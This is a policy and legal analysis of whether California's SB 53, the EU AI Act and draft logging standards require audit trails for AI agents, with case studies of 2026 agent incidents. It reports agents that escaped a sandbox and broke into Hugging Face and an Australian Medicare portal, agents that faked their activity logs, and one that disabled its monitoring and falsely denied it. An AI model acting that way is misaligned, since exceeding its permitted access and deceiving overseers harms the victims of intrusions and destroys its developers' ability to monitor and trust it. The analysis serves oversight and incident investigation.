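California's SB 53 applies to companies that build the most powerful AI models. Unlike the Texas act, it requires companies to write documents, send some of them to the state and keep certain information for five years. Vendors cite the act as a reason to log what agents do, perhaps because of these requirements, but the five-year rule covers much less information than an agent's log contains.

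Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes its approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

### Whom the act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, regulates "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do that many. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

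The shop is neither, because it rents a model and has not trained one. Even if it fine-tuned the model on its old support emails, it would probably stay outside the act. Fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 operations, but the definition refers to computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. Containment AI's advice that businesses using other companies' AI tools need audit trails therefore has no basis in the act's text.

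### What developers must publish, send and keep

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

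| Duty | Who has it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | By the time of release |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
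| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Tell a suitable authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
| Keep the unredacted version of information removed from published documents | All frontier developers | Five years |

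The transparency report is mostly a product description that gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also use it to summarize their risk assessments and the results, and to explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

The safety framework matters more for logging. It must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, including how it identifies critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The act leaves the methods to the developer, but the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if it does not. A large developer that wrote "we log every action our internal agents take" in its framework would therefore be legally bound to do so, though it could later drop the promise by publishing a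 new version with a justification.

### What exactly must be retained

A developer may remove information from a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and "retain the unredacted information for five years", which is the only retention period in the act.

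Suppose a developer publishes this sentence: "In 200 test runs, the model switched off its monitoring three times, by [redacted]." The developer must keep the redacted words but need not keep the logs of the 200 runs, even though nobody could check the figure of three without them. A developer that publishes its reports in full has nothing to retain under this rule. The rule also does not cover incident reports or summaries of internal risk, because developers send those to the state and do not publish them.

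The act does not specify when the five-year retention period begins or how to store the information. Because the developer holds the only complete copy, it could rewrite a redacted passage without anyone noticing. Publishing a salted hash of the full document alongside the redacted one would let the attorney general detect the change, but the act does not require this.

There may also be no penalty for failing to retain redacted information. The penalties apply only to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or fail to follow their own framework. The attorney general might argue that a document with an unsupported redaction was never "compliant", but that would stretch the wording.

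### Why developers need action logs anyway

The best argument for logs under SB 53 is a practical need, and it comes from the duty to report incidents. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

| What happens | What else the act requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
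| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from that risk, presumably on the scale described above |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, and no evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour |

Deception is the strongest case for keeping records. It may injure no one, so there may be no victim to report it, and the model is misleading the systems that would normally raise an alarm. The developer can hardly notice the deception unless it can compare the model's reports with its actions. It also needs the task instructions, to tell whether an evaluation was designed to produce the behaviour, and a record of which systems the model could reach, to judge the risk.

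An ordinary log may not be enough, because an agent that deceives its developer may also falsify the log. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, outside investigators found that OpenAI agents involved in a 2026 incident had faked parts of their activity logs. The developer therefore needs at least one record that the agent cannot write to, such as a log kept outside the harness. In the experiment described earlier, such a log revealed all 28 falsified entries.

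Loss of control requires an injury, which is usually easy to notice, but the cause of the injury may be much less obvious. Suppose an agent changes the settings at a chemical plant and a worker is burned. The plant's instruments show the new settings, but only a record of the agent's instructions and tool calls could show whether an employee asked for the change, an attacker planted the instruction or the model ignored its limits. The 15-day deadline makes such a record more important, because the developer cannot count on reproducing the run in time.

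Logs can also help a developer defend itself against liability for its statements. The ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that says it followed its framework could more easily show that the statement was reasonable if it had kept the supporting test results and logs. As in Texas, the same records could also prove that the developer knew the statement was false.

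Deloitte was therefore right that the reporting deadlines create a need for monitoring. How much the developer must record is less clear, because the report itself can be very short. The state's reporting system has to ask for only four things, so an invented report might look like this:

```
date           3 March 2027
reason         Deception of developer to evade monitoring, showing
               materially increased catastrophic risk
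description    An agent switched off a monitor during a coding task
               and reported that it was still running.
internal use   yes
```

The developer can amend the report if it learns more, so it doesn't need a full reconstruction within 15 days. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) objects that reports this thin would omit most of what officials need, such as how long the developer took to detect the incident, what prompts and incentives the model had, and whether similar incidents had happened before. A good audit trail could help answer all three questions.

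The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that keeps few records will miss incidents and may never have to report them. The safety framework partly addresses this problem, but only for large developers, who must describe how they identify incidents and then follow that description. Smaller frontier developers don't have this duty.

The developer that supplies the shop's model can see the text that the harness sends and the model's replies, but not whether the payment went through. If a serious incident happened in a customer's systems, the developer might need the customer's logs to explain it, and could require access to them by contract. This is the most plausible form of EverWorker's prediction that the burden will shift to users. The prediction makes sense for a customer that runs agents in a chemical plant, but not for the shop, because a mistaken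 $180 refund is far from a critical safety incident.

### What the act leaves out

SB 53 does not specify a log format, require tamper evidence or oblige developers to trace data. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state AI laws require incident reports without specifying what evidence developers must keep or what investigation follows. SB 53 also does not empower California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, to demand the logs behind them. A developer therefore needs a log that it can rely on itself, protected from its own agents and from intruders, but the act does not require that outsiders be able to verify it.

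The act relies partly on employees to fill this gap. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing critical safety incidents who tell the attorney general that the company has violated the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who knew that the company had hidden an incident could report it, even if the hash chain was intact and showed no sign of the incident.

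Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores the act against ten principles from a framework called the AI Life Cycle Core Principles. No score is higher than "Partial". Data stewardship gets the lowest rating, "Absent", because the act has no provisions on where training data came from, who owns the rights to it or how good it is. Accountability is rated "Vague", partly because the act does not require traceability.

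The act's text supports both findings. Training data is not among the framework's ten subjects or the required contents of a transparency report, and no provision requires a developer to trace an action back to its source. The "Absent" rating is about training data, though, not the emails and database rows that an agent uses. The act does not require developers to trace those either, but that conclusion comes from the statute rather than the rating.

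SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, summarise the results of their assessments and report certain incidents, so Stanford Law School understates the act when it describes it as merely providing "disclosure of intentions". The low scores are evidence against any claim that SB 53 requires lineage software, though a vendor could use them to argue that the software is a good idea.

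### California rules that do require data records

Another California law, AB 2013, covers the training data that SB 53 omits. According to the summary at the start of SB 53, a developer that makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians must, from 1 January 2026, post documentation about the data used to train it. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022 and substantial modifications to them. The summary gives no minimum for computing power or revenue, so the duty appears to reach far more companies than SB 53 does.

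If the shop trained its own support model and offered it to the public, it might have to publish such documentation. It would then have an express duty to disclose where data came from, but only for training data.

California's employment rules come closer than SB 53 to requiring an audit trail from a business that only uses AI. Regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council require employers to keep records from automated decision systems for at least four years, whereas SB 53 sets no minimum retention period for any log. If the shop used an agent to screen job applicants, it would be expressly required to keep data about those decisions, though not about refunds. The regulations do not require hashes, signatures or outside witnesses.

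In September 2026, Newsom signed further employment laws. One prohibits employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). An employer could comply without keeping a record, but would then have trouble proving that a person had reviewed the decision. As with refund approvals, the log would need to show what the reviewer saw and whether they ever disagreed with the system.

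Legislation signed the same day bans the removal of digital watermarks and gives people access to metadata that helps show whether AI generated a piece of content. These rules cover the origin of finished content, not the data an agent used to produce it.

### Whether anyone reported an agent incident

The first major test of the act's incident definitions came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so deception was the only category that might apply. Arnold and Llerena examined each of its conditions.

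They found it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew if the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later finding that the agents had faked activity logs makes deception much more likely. The act's exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore probably overstates the exclusion when it reports that the act "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

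The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The act's definition of that risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but only if there is a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena considered this incident far from harm on that scale. Better logs could show whether the agents lied to OpenAI, but not how much that lie changed the chance of a future disaster.

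Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That reading is defensible, though the faked logs could support another. The European Union's rules led to a different result, at least on notification. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI informed EU authorities about the same incident.

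Mission Local adds that SB 53 did not cover the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or an earlier one in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. No company or official appears to have said publicly that anyone reported an agent incident under the act. Someone may have done so confidentially, because the act exempts these reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated figures each year, but these may not show whether a particular incident was reported.

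### Guidance and enforcement

The state has issued little guidance on evidence. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's page for the reporting portal, lists the two kinds of submission accepted and repeats parts of the statute, but gives developers no advice on which logs to preserve. The act lets the office adopt regulations only to recognise equivalent federal reporting standards, so a rule on log formats would probably need new legislation.

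Enforcement has also been limited. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, but there was no public sign of a penalty under SB 53 by early December. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

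Bauer-Kahan's remark points to a weakness in the act. The public can check whether a developer has posted a framework, but without access to internal records, it usually can't check whether the developer follows it.

### Proposals to strengthen the act

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This duty would be much closer to a logging requirement than anything in the current act, though developers could monitor models without keeping records.

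Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and to have outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an emergency shutdown.

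Independent verification could matter more for audit trails than the wider reporting. An outside verifier would have reason to distrust logs that the developer could rewrite, and might insist on signed records or copies held elsewhere. Two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set standards for independent AI assessors, but neither requires developers to use them.

None of the new proposals had become law by early December. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an executive order the following week to prepare agencies for them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the decision on a special legislative session will probably fall to the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "full incident reporting" and independent verification.

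The changes could spread, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws with the same definition of a critical safety incident. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others, argues that California must ensure developers report enough information about serious incidents. It treats the state's early choices as a model for other governments.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

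A federal law could override much of SB 53, which provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (March 2026) described the federal government as moving to preempt state oversight of AI. The American Bazaar reports that the federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI regulations.

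A task force can bring lawsuits, but only a court, Congress or a valid federal rule could stop California from enforcing SB 53. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Mission Local, and the act appears to have remained in force through early December. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects a national law in early 2027 and wants it to include mandatory safety standards. Depending on its text, such a law could strengthen the case for audit trails, or weaken it by displacing SB 53 without replacing its reporting duties.

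SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, and failing to meet it would violate the California act.

That option may soon matter because, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force began work in October on a process for AI developers to report incidents to federal officials. If the final process specified which logs to preserve and California recognised it, developers that chose the federal route would have an express duty to keep those logs, enforceable under SB 53, even if California never amended the act.

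## A law that orders logging in words: the EU AI Act

NIST's profile and the Texas and California acts let most companies decide whether to log what their agents do. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, expressly requires logging, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. That requirement does not apply yet, and it does not require the logs to be verifiable.

### Who must log, and who must keep the logs

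Under the act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds an agent for itself is usually both.

Article 12 is a rule about how systems are designed. High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*. A system could satisfy that wording with its logging switched off, but deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so a company that turned logging off against those instructions would be in breach.

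Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If an agent runs on its provider's servers, the provider may have the only log, leaving the deployer with nothing to keep. If a third company supplies the model, the provider and that supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, which could include the supplier's logs.

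Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. A company with no log can truthfully tell the Texas attorney general that it has none, but under the EU act it would be admitting a violation if it was required to have one.

### A hiring agent and a refund agent

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply these tests.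 The guidelines are not binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the final version was due by the end of the year.

Suppose the shop is hiring for a warehouse in Dublin and receives 400 applications. It uses three linked agents. The first converts each CV to a standard layout, the second scores the CV against the job description, and the third invites the twenty highest-scoring applicants to an interview.

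This system is high-risk because Annex III covers filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The agent that converts CVs might be exempt on its own, since it only prepares the material. But the European Commission treats components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system, and specifically includes agents that work through linked actions. Letting a recruiter overrule the scores would not change the classification, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

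If the shop adapted a general office agent to score applicants, it would change the agent's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to make sure that the system could log events. The original seller would normally have to help, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because no use listed in Annex III covers refunds for household goods. The closest example in the draft guidelines is a system that handles complaints about loan decisions, which the European Commission places outside the credit category as long as it does not assess anyone's creditworthiness. An agent that settles complaints about coffee machines is even further from that category. Articles 12, 19 and 26 would therefore not require the shop to keep a log of the $180 refund,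 although tax and accounting rules would presumably still require a record of the payment.

The answer could change if the shop also let the agent decide which customers could pay in instalments, because the agent would then be assessing creditworthiness. The draft treats consumer credit as an essential service but excludes "leisure/travel loans", so credit for a coffee machine is a borderline case. An agent that only looked for fraudulent refund claims would not fall under the credit category.

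The European Commission would also class an agent as high-risk if its vendor advertises it as suitable for any task and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Ruling them out only in a line of the terms of service would not be enough. The high-risk classification would require the vendor to build in logging. It is less clear whether the shop would have to keep logs of refunds made with such an agent.

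The classification depends on purpose, so it can miss serious harm. The EU logging duty would not cover the refund agent in the Texas example, even though the agent's log would be the best evidence that it refused claims more often when they were written in Vietnamese.

### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 does not list the events that most systems must log. It requires logs that provide a suitable level of traceability and record events relevant to three purposes:

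- identifying situations in which the system may become a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition cameras, are the exception. Their logs must at least show when each use started and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

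| Test | Most high-risk systems, including the hiring agent | Remote biometric identification |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Events relevant to the three purposes | The same, plus the four required items |
| Integrity | No requirement in Article 12 | No requirement in Article 12 |
| Attribution | No required field | The people who verified the result |
| Data lineage | No required field | The database and the matching input |
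| Retention | At least six months | At least six months |
| Verifiability | No requirement | No requirement |

The purposes still imply much of what the hiring agent's log should contain. Suppose the agent starts giving older applicants lower scores after a model update. Nobody could detect this from a log of tool calls alone. The provider would need the scores, the model's version and enough of each application to compare similar candidates. An express duty makes these details necessary in practice, so a company that left them out would have trouble arguing that its log was adequate.

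Some readings go further. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects Article 12 with tools that trace a model back to its training data. Such tracing may help explain a fault, but Article 12 covers events the system records and does not require a history of every dataset. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are "conformance-insufficient" when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs do not capture.

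The paper is right about the failures, and a company should want to know if a recruiter accepts every ranking within two seconds. But its argument is weaker as a reading of the law, because legislators required the names of human reviewers for biometric systems but not for hiring systems.

A duty to make logs tamper-evident is even harder to find. As under SB 53, a company needs a log that intruders and its own agents cannot alter, and the act's separate cybersecurity requirements, in Article 15, support this. But none of the three purposes requires protection against tampering by the company that keeps the log. The shop could store the hiring agent's records in an ordinary database for six months, and Article 12 would not require a hash chain, a signature or an outside copy.

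The act relies on investigators and penalties instead. The EU's AI Office directly supervises some systems, including many whose provider also makes the underlying model. It can inspect those systems, order a company to retain all data needed to assess compliance, and seek fines for giving incorrect information. A retention order could stop routine deletion during an investigation, but it could not restore a score that someone had changed before the order, and the investigators might never learn of the change.

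### The standards meant to fill the gaps

Two technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into requirements engineers can implement. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, and companies are meant to use it with a risk management system.

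The European standard EN 18229-1 is more closely tied to the act. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* reports that the draft includes requirements for:

- implementing the logging;
- using risk management to choose which events to log;
- supporting the provider's monitoring after release;
- supporting the deployer's monitoring;
- explaining the logs in the instructions for use;
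- remote biometric identification.

It also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as changes in its data or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings. For the hiring agent, a new model would be an internal change, and a sudden rise in applications from another country would be an external one.

EN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for further help, but VDE describes EN 18229-1 as the one intended to become a harmonised standard. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Using a standard is voluntary, and a provider can try to prove compliance another way.

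Both standards were still drafts in mid-2026. National bodies voted on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith reported in the newsletter article *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that by 5 June ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and EN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European version of the ISO standard.

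iTeh Standards' summary mentions auditability, security and privacy. These words do not establish that an outsider could verify a log that follows the standard, so anyone buying a product advertised as compliant with ISO/IEC 24970 should ask separately who holds the keys and whether an independent copy exists.

### The dates that now apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging duties, which were originally due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that start date. Vendors' pages and the Agent Audit Trail draft give the original date.

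| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. But they allow the European Commission to limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products if other EU product laws provide equivalent protection.

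There is also an exception for systems already in use. If a provider puts a hiring agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception also covers later copies of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

This exception could weaken the logging duty for years, although providers change agents often and a significant design change would end it. Replacing the model behind the hiring agent could easily alter which applicants it prefers, so there is a good argument that this counts as a significant design change. It is less clear whether editing one line of its instructions would count. A provider that wants to rely on the exception should keep a dated record of every version, because it could not otherwise show that the design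 had stayed the same.

### Is such a duty worth having?

The best argument for a logging duty is that the people an agent harms usually cannot keep their own evidence. A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, while the employer has the scores. If the employer suspects the scores are discriminatory, it has a reason not to keep them. When logging is voluntary, organizations therefore tend to keep the fewest records in the cases where outsiders most need them.

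The EU act also gives investigators a way to obtain those records. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce equality law can ask the authority supervising AI systems for documents kept under the act, and that authority can request them from the provider or deployer. An equality body could then compare the scores of hundreds of applicants, which no single applicant could do.

Companies object to the cost. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that groups including more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause. The European Parliament and Council accepted that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is a better reason for delaying the duty than for abolishing it. Writing the records adds little to the cost. Companies spend more on working out which events matter, protecting the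 records and paying people to review them. Clear standards would at least reduce the cost of working out which events matter.

Data protection is a more serious objection. The hiring agent's log could contain work histories, home addresses and hints about applicants' health, and the company must keep it even if nobody complains. The AI Act does not override the GDPR, and Article 26(6) allows data protection law to change the six-month minimum. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs to meet a legal obligation. These rules probably justify keeping relevant log entries for six months, but not copying every CV into the log in case it proves useful. Storing the CVs separately and logging only salted hashes of them would reduce the risk.

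Six months may also be too short. Suppose the agent rejects an applicant on 3 March 2028, and the shop notices a pattern in its annual hiring figures the following January. If the shop keeps logs only for the minimum period, it will have deleted the March entries in September. Under California's employment rules, it would have had to keep them for four years. The EU shop should arguably keep them longer than six months too, because the period must suit the system's purpose, but the act does not specify how long that is for hiring.

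The remaining objection is that companies will store logs that nobody reads. Article 26(5) partly addresses this by requiring deployers to monitor high-risk systems, suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. But it does not specify who should read the logs or how often. IAPP lists proof of monitoring and log retention among the gaps in deployers' evidence. A shop could reduce that gap by having someone compare the agent's scores across groups of applicants every month, and by recording who did it and what they changed.

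## Evidence after an incident: the 2026 agent cases and the federal key practices

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had kept enough records to work out later what the agent had done, but it appears to have found the incident only when it reviewed old runs. OpenAI then took another month to tell the agency that ran the site.

### The Medicare portal

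The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Much of the public evidence comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the minister for government services released on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except that the date of the public announcement comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

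| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
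| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal. According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

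### Who held which records

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so its records of the June run must have lasted until the review. They might not have lasted that long if a customer had been running the agent. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives OpenAI's default retention for API customers as 30 days, and as zero under some contracts. On a 30-day schedule, OpenAI's copy would have expired on 19 July, more than three weeks before its security team documented the breach, so the customer would have needed its own copy.

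Services Australia apparently did not detect the breach on its own, since it began investigating only after reading the email. Penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, helped it confirm that the vulnerability existed. That made OpenAI's account plausible, but a test in September cannot establish what the agent did in June. To establish that, the agency would need the portal's own logs from 19 June, which were almost three months old when the email arrived. An agency that deletes such logs after 60 days would have only the AI company's account of what its agent did.

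OpenAI wrote that its review "found no evidence" that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way back in. That would be close to proof that the agent did none of these things if OpenAI had logged every command it sent and every reply from the server, but would mean much less if the harness had dropped some calls, as SWE-agent's did in the experiment described earlier. Albanese was careful to say only that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

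It is also unclear what the agent took. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The program files and settings in OpenAI's email would fit that description, but Information Age refers to non-public data, which might mean something more. Data lineage would help show where the material went afterwards. The agent may have copied some of it into its answer, and OpenAI may have stored it with the rest of the run. The extent of the problem was also uncertain, since *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

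OpenAI offered to brief the agency and provide "supporting evidence". The most useful evidence would be the raw, timestamped record of the run, because the agency could compare each request with its own server logs. OpenAI and Services Australia kept their records separately and had no reason to collude, so a match would be strong evidence even without cryptography. A hash registered with an outside service in June would add protection against later editing, though there is no sign that OpenAI altered anything.

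### Noticing, and telling someone

For up to 54 of the 83 days before the email, nobody at OpenAI had documented the breach, and better monitoring of the logs might have shortened that period. OpenAI knew about the breach for the next 29 days, so the quality of the record does not explain that part of the delay. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline would have expired by 27 August, but it applies only to much graver incidents, and the report would have gone to California. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. According to Hollingworth, Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

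iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI, the agent's developer, noticed the Hugging Face break-in only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. Victims and developers therefore can't rely on each other to read logs and notice an intrusion.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). An agent's account can suggest where to look, but investigators can test it only against a record the agent cannot write to, which rules out logs like those the Hugging Face agents faked.

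### What investigators need from a log

The 2025 paper *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: factors in the system, such as its training data; factors in its surroundings, such as a prompt injection; and the agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. According to the paper, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used to tell these causes apart.

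In the shop's case, a refund of $180 for an $18 item could have any of these causes. If the log showed $18 in both the email and the database, that would rule out a false record and suggest that the model made the error. But the payment tool's instructions might be at fault if they specified amounts in a different unit, and the log of calls alone would not show that.

Darinor finds that reviews of agent incidents tend to have trouble answering three questions even when all the logging worked: what the model saw, why it chose a tool, and whose authority it used. Darinor recommends saving the full context before each model call, the sources of the data, and a hash of the agent's configuration, all in storage the agent can't rewrite. These records would answer the first question, and they would answer the third if the organization also saved the delegation token. The second is harder because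 an investigator can use the saved context to rerun the call, but the context doesn't contain the reason the model chose the tool.

Darinor also argues that the harness is the only layer that touches everything worth recording. That is a good reason to record there, but not only there, because a harness can omit its own failures from its records.

Some of the evidence an investigator needs has to exist before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, advises companies to list the identities their AI systems use, including shared keys, service accounts and delegation tokens. Saul also advises them to map where data flows, including the sources an agent searches and the model's inputs and outputs. If the shop had such a list of identities, an investigator would know within minutes which agents could have used the refund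 key. Working this out during an incident could take days, and some of the keys might have changed by then.

It is hard to estimate how many deployed agents could supply all this. Dai and colleagues found no independently checkable record in any of sixteen agent frameworks, which is discouraging. But companies can add their own logging when they build on a framework, and the framework's source code does not show how many have done so.

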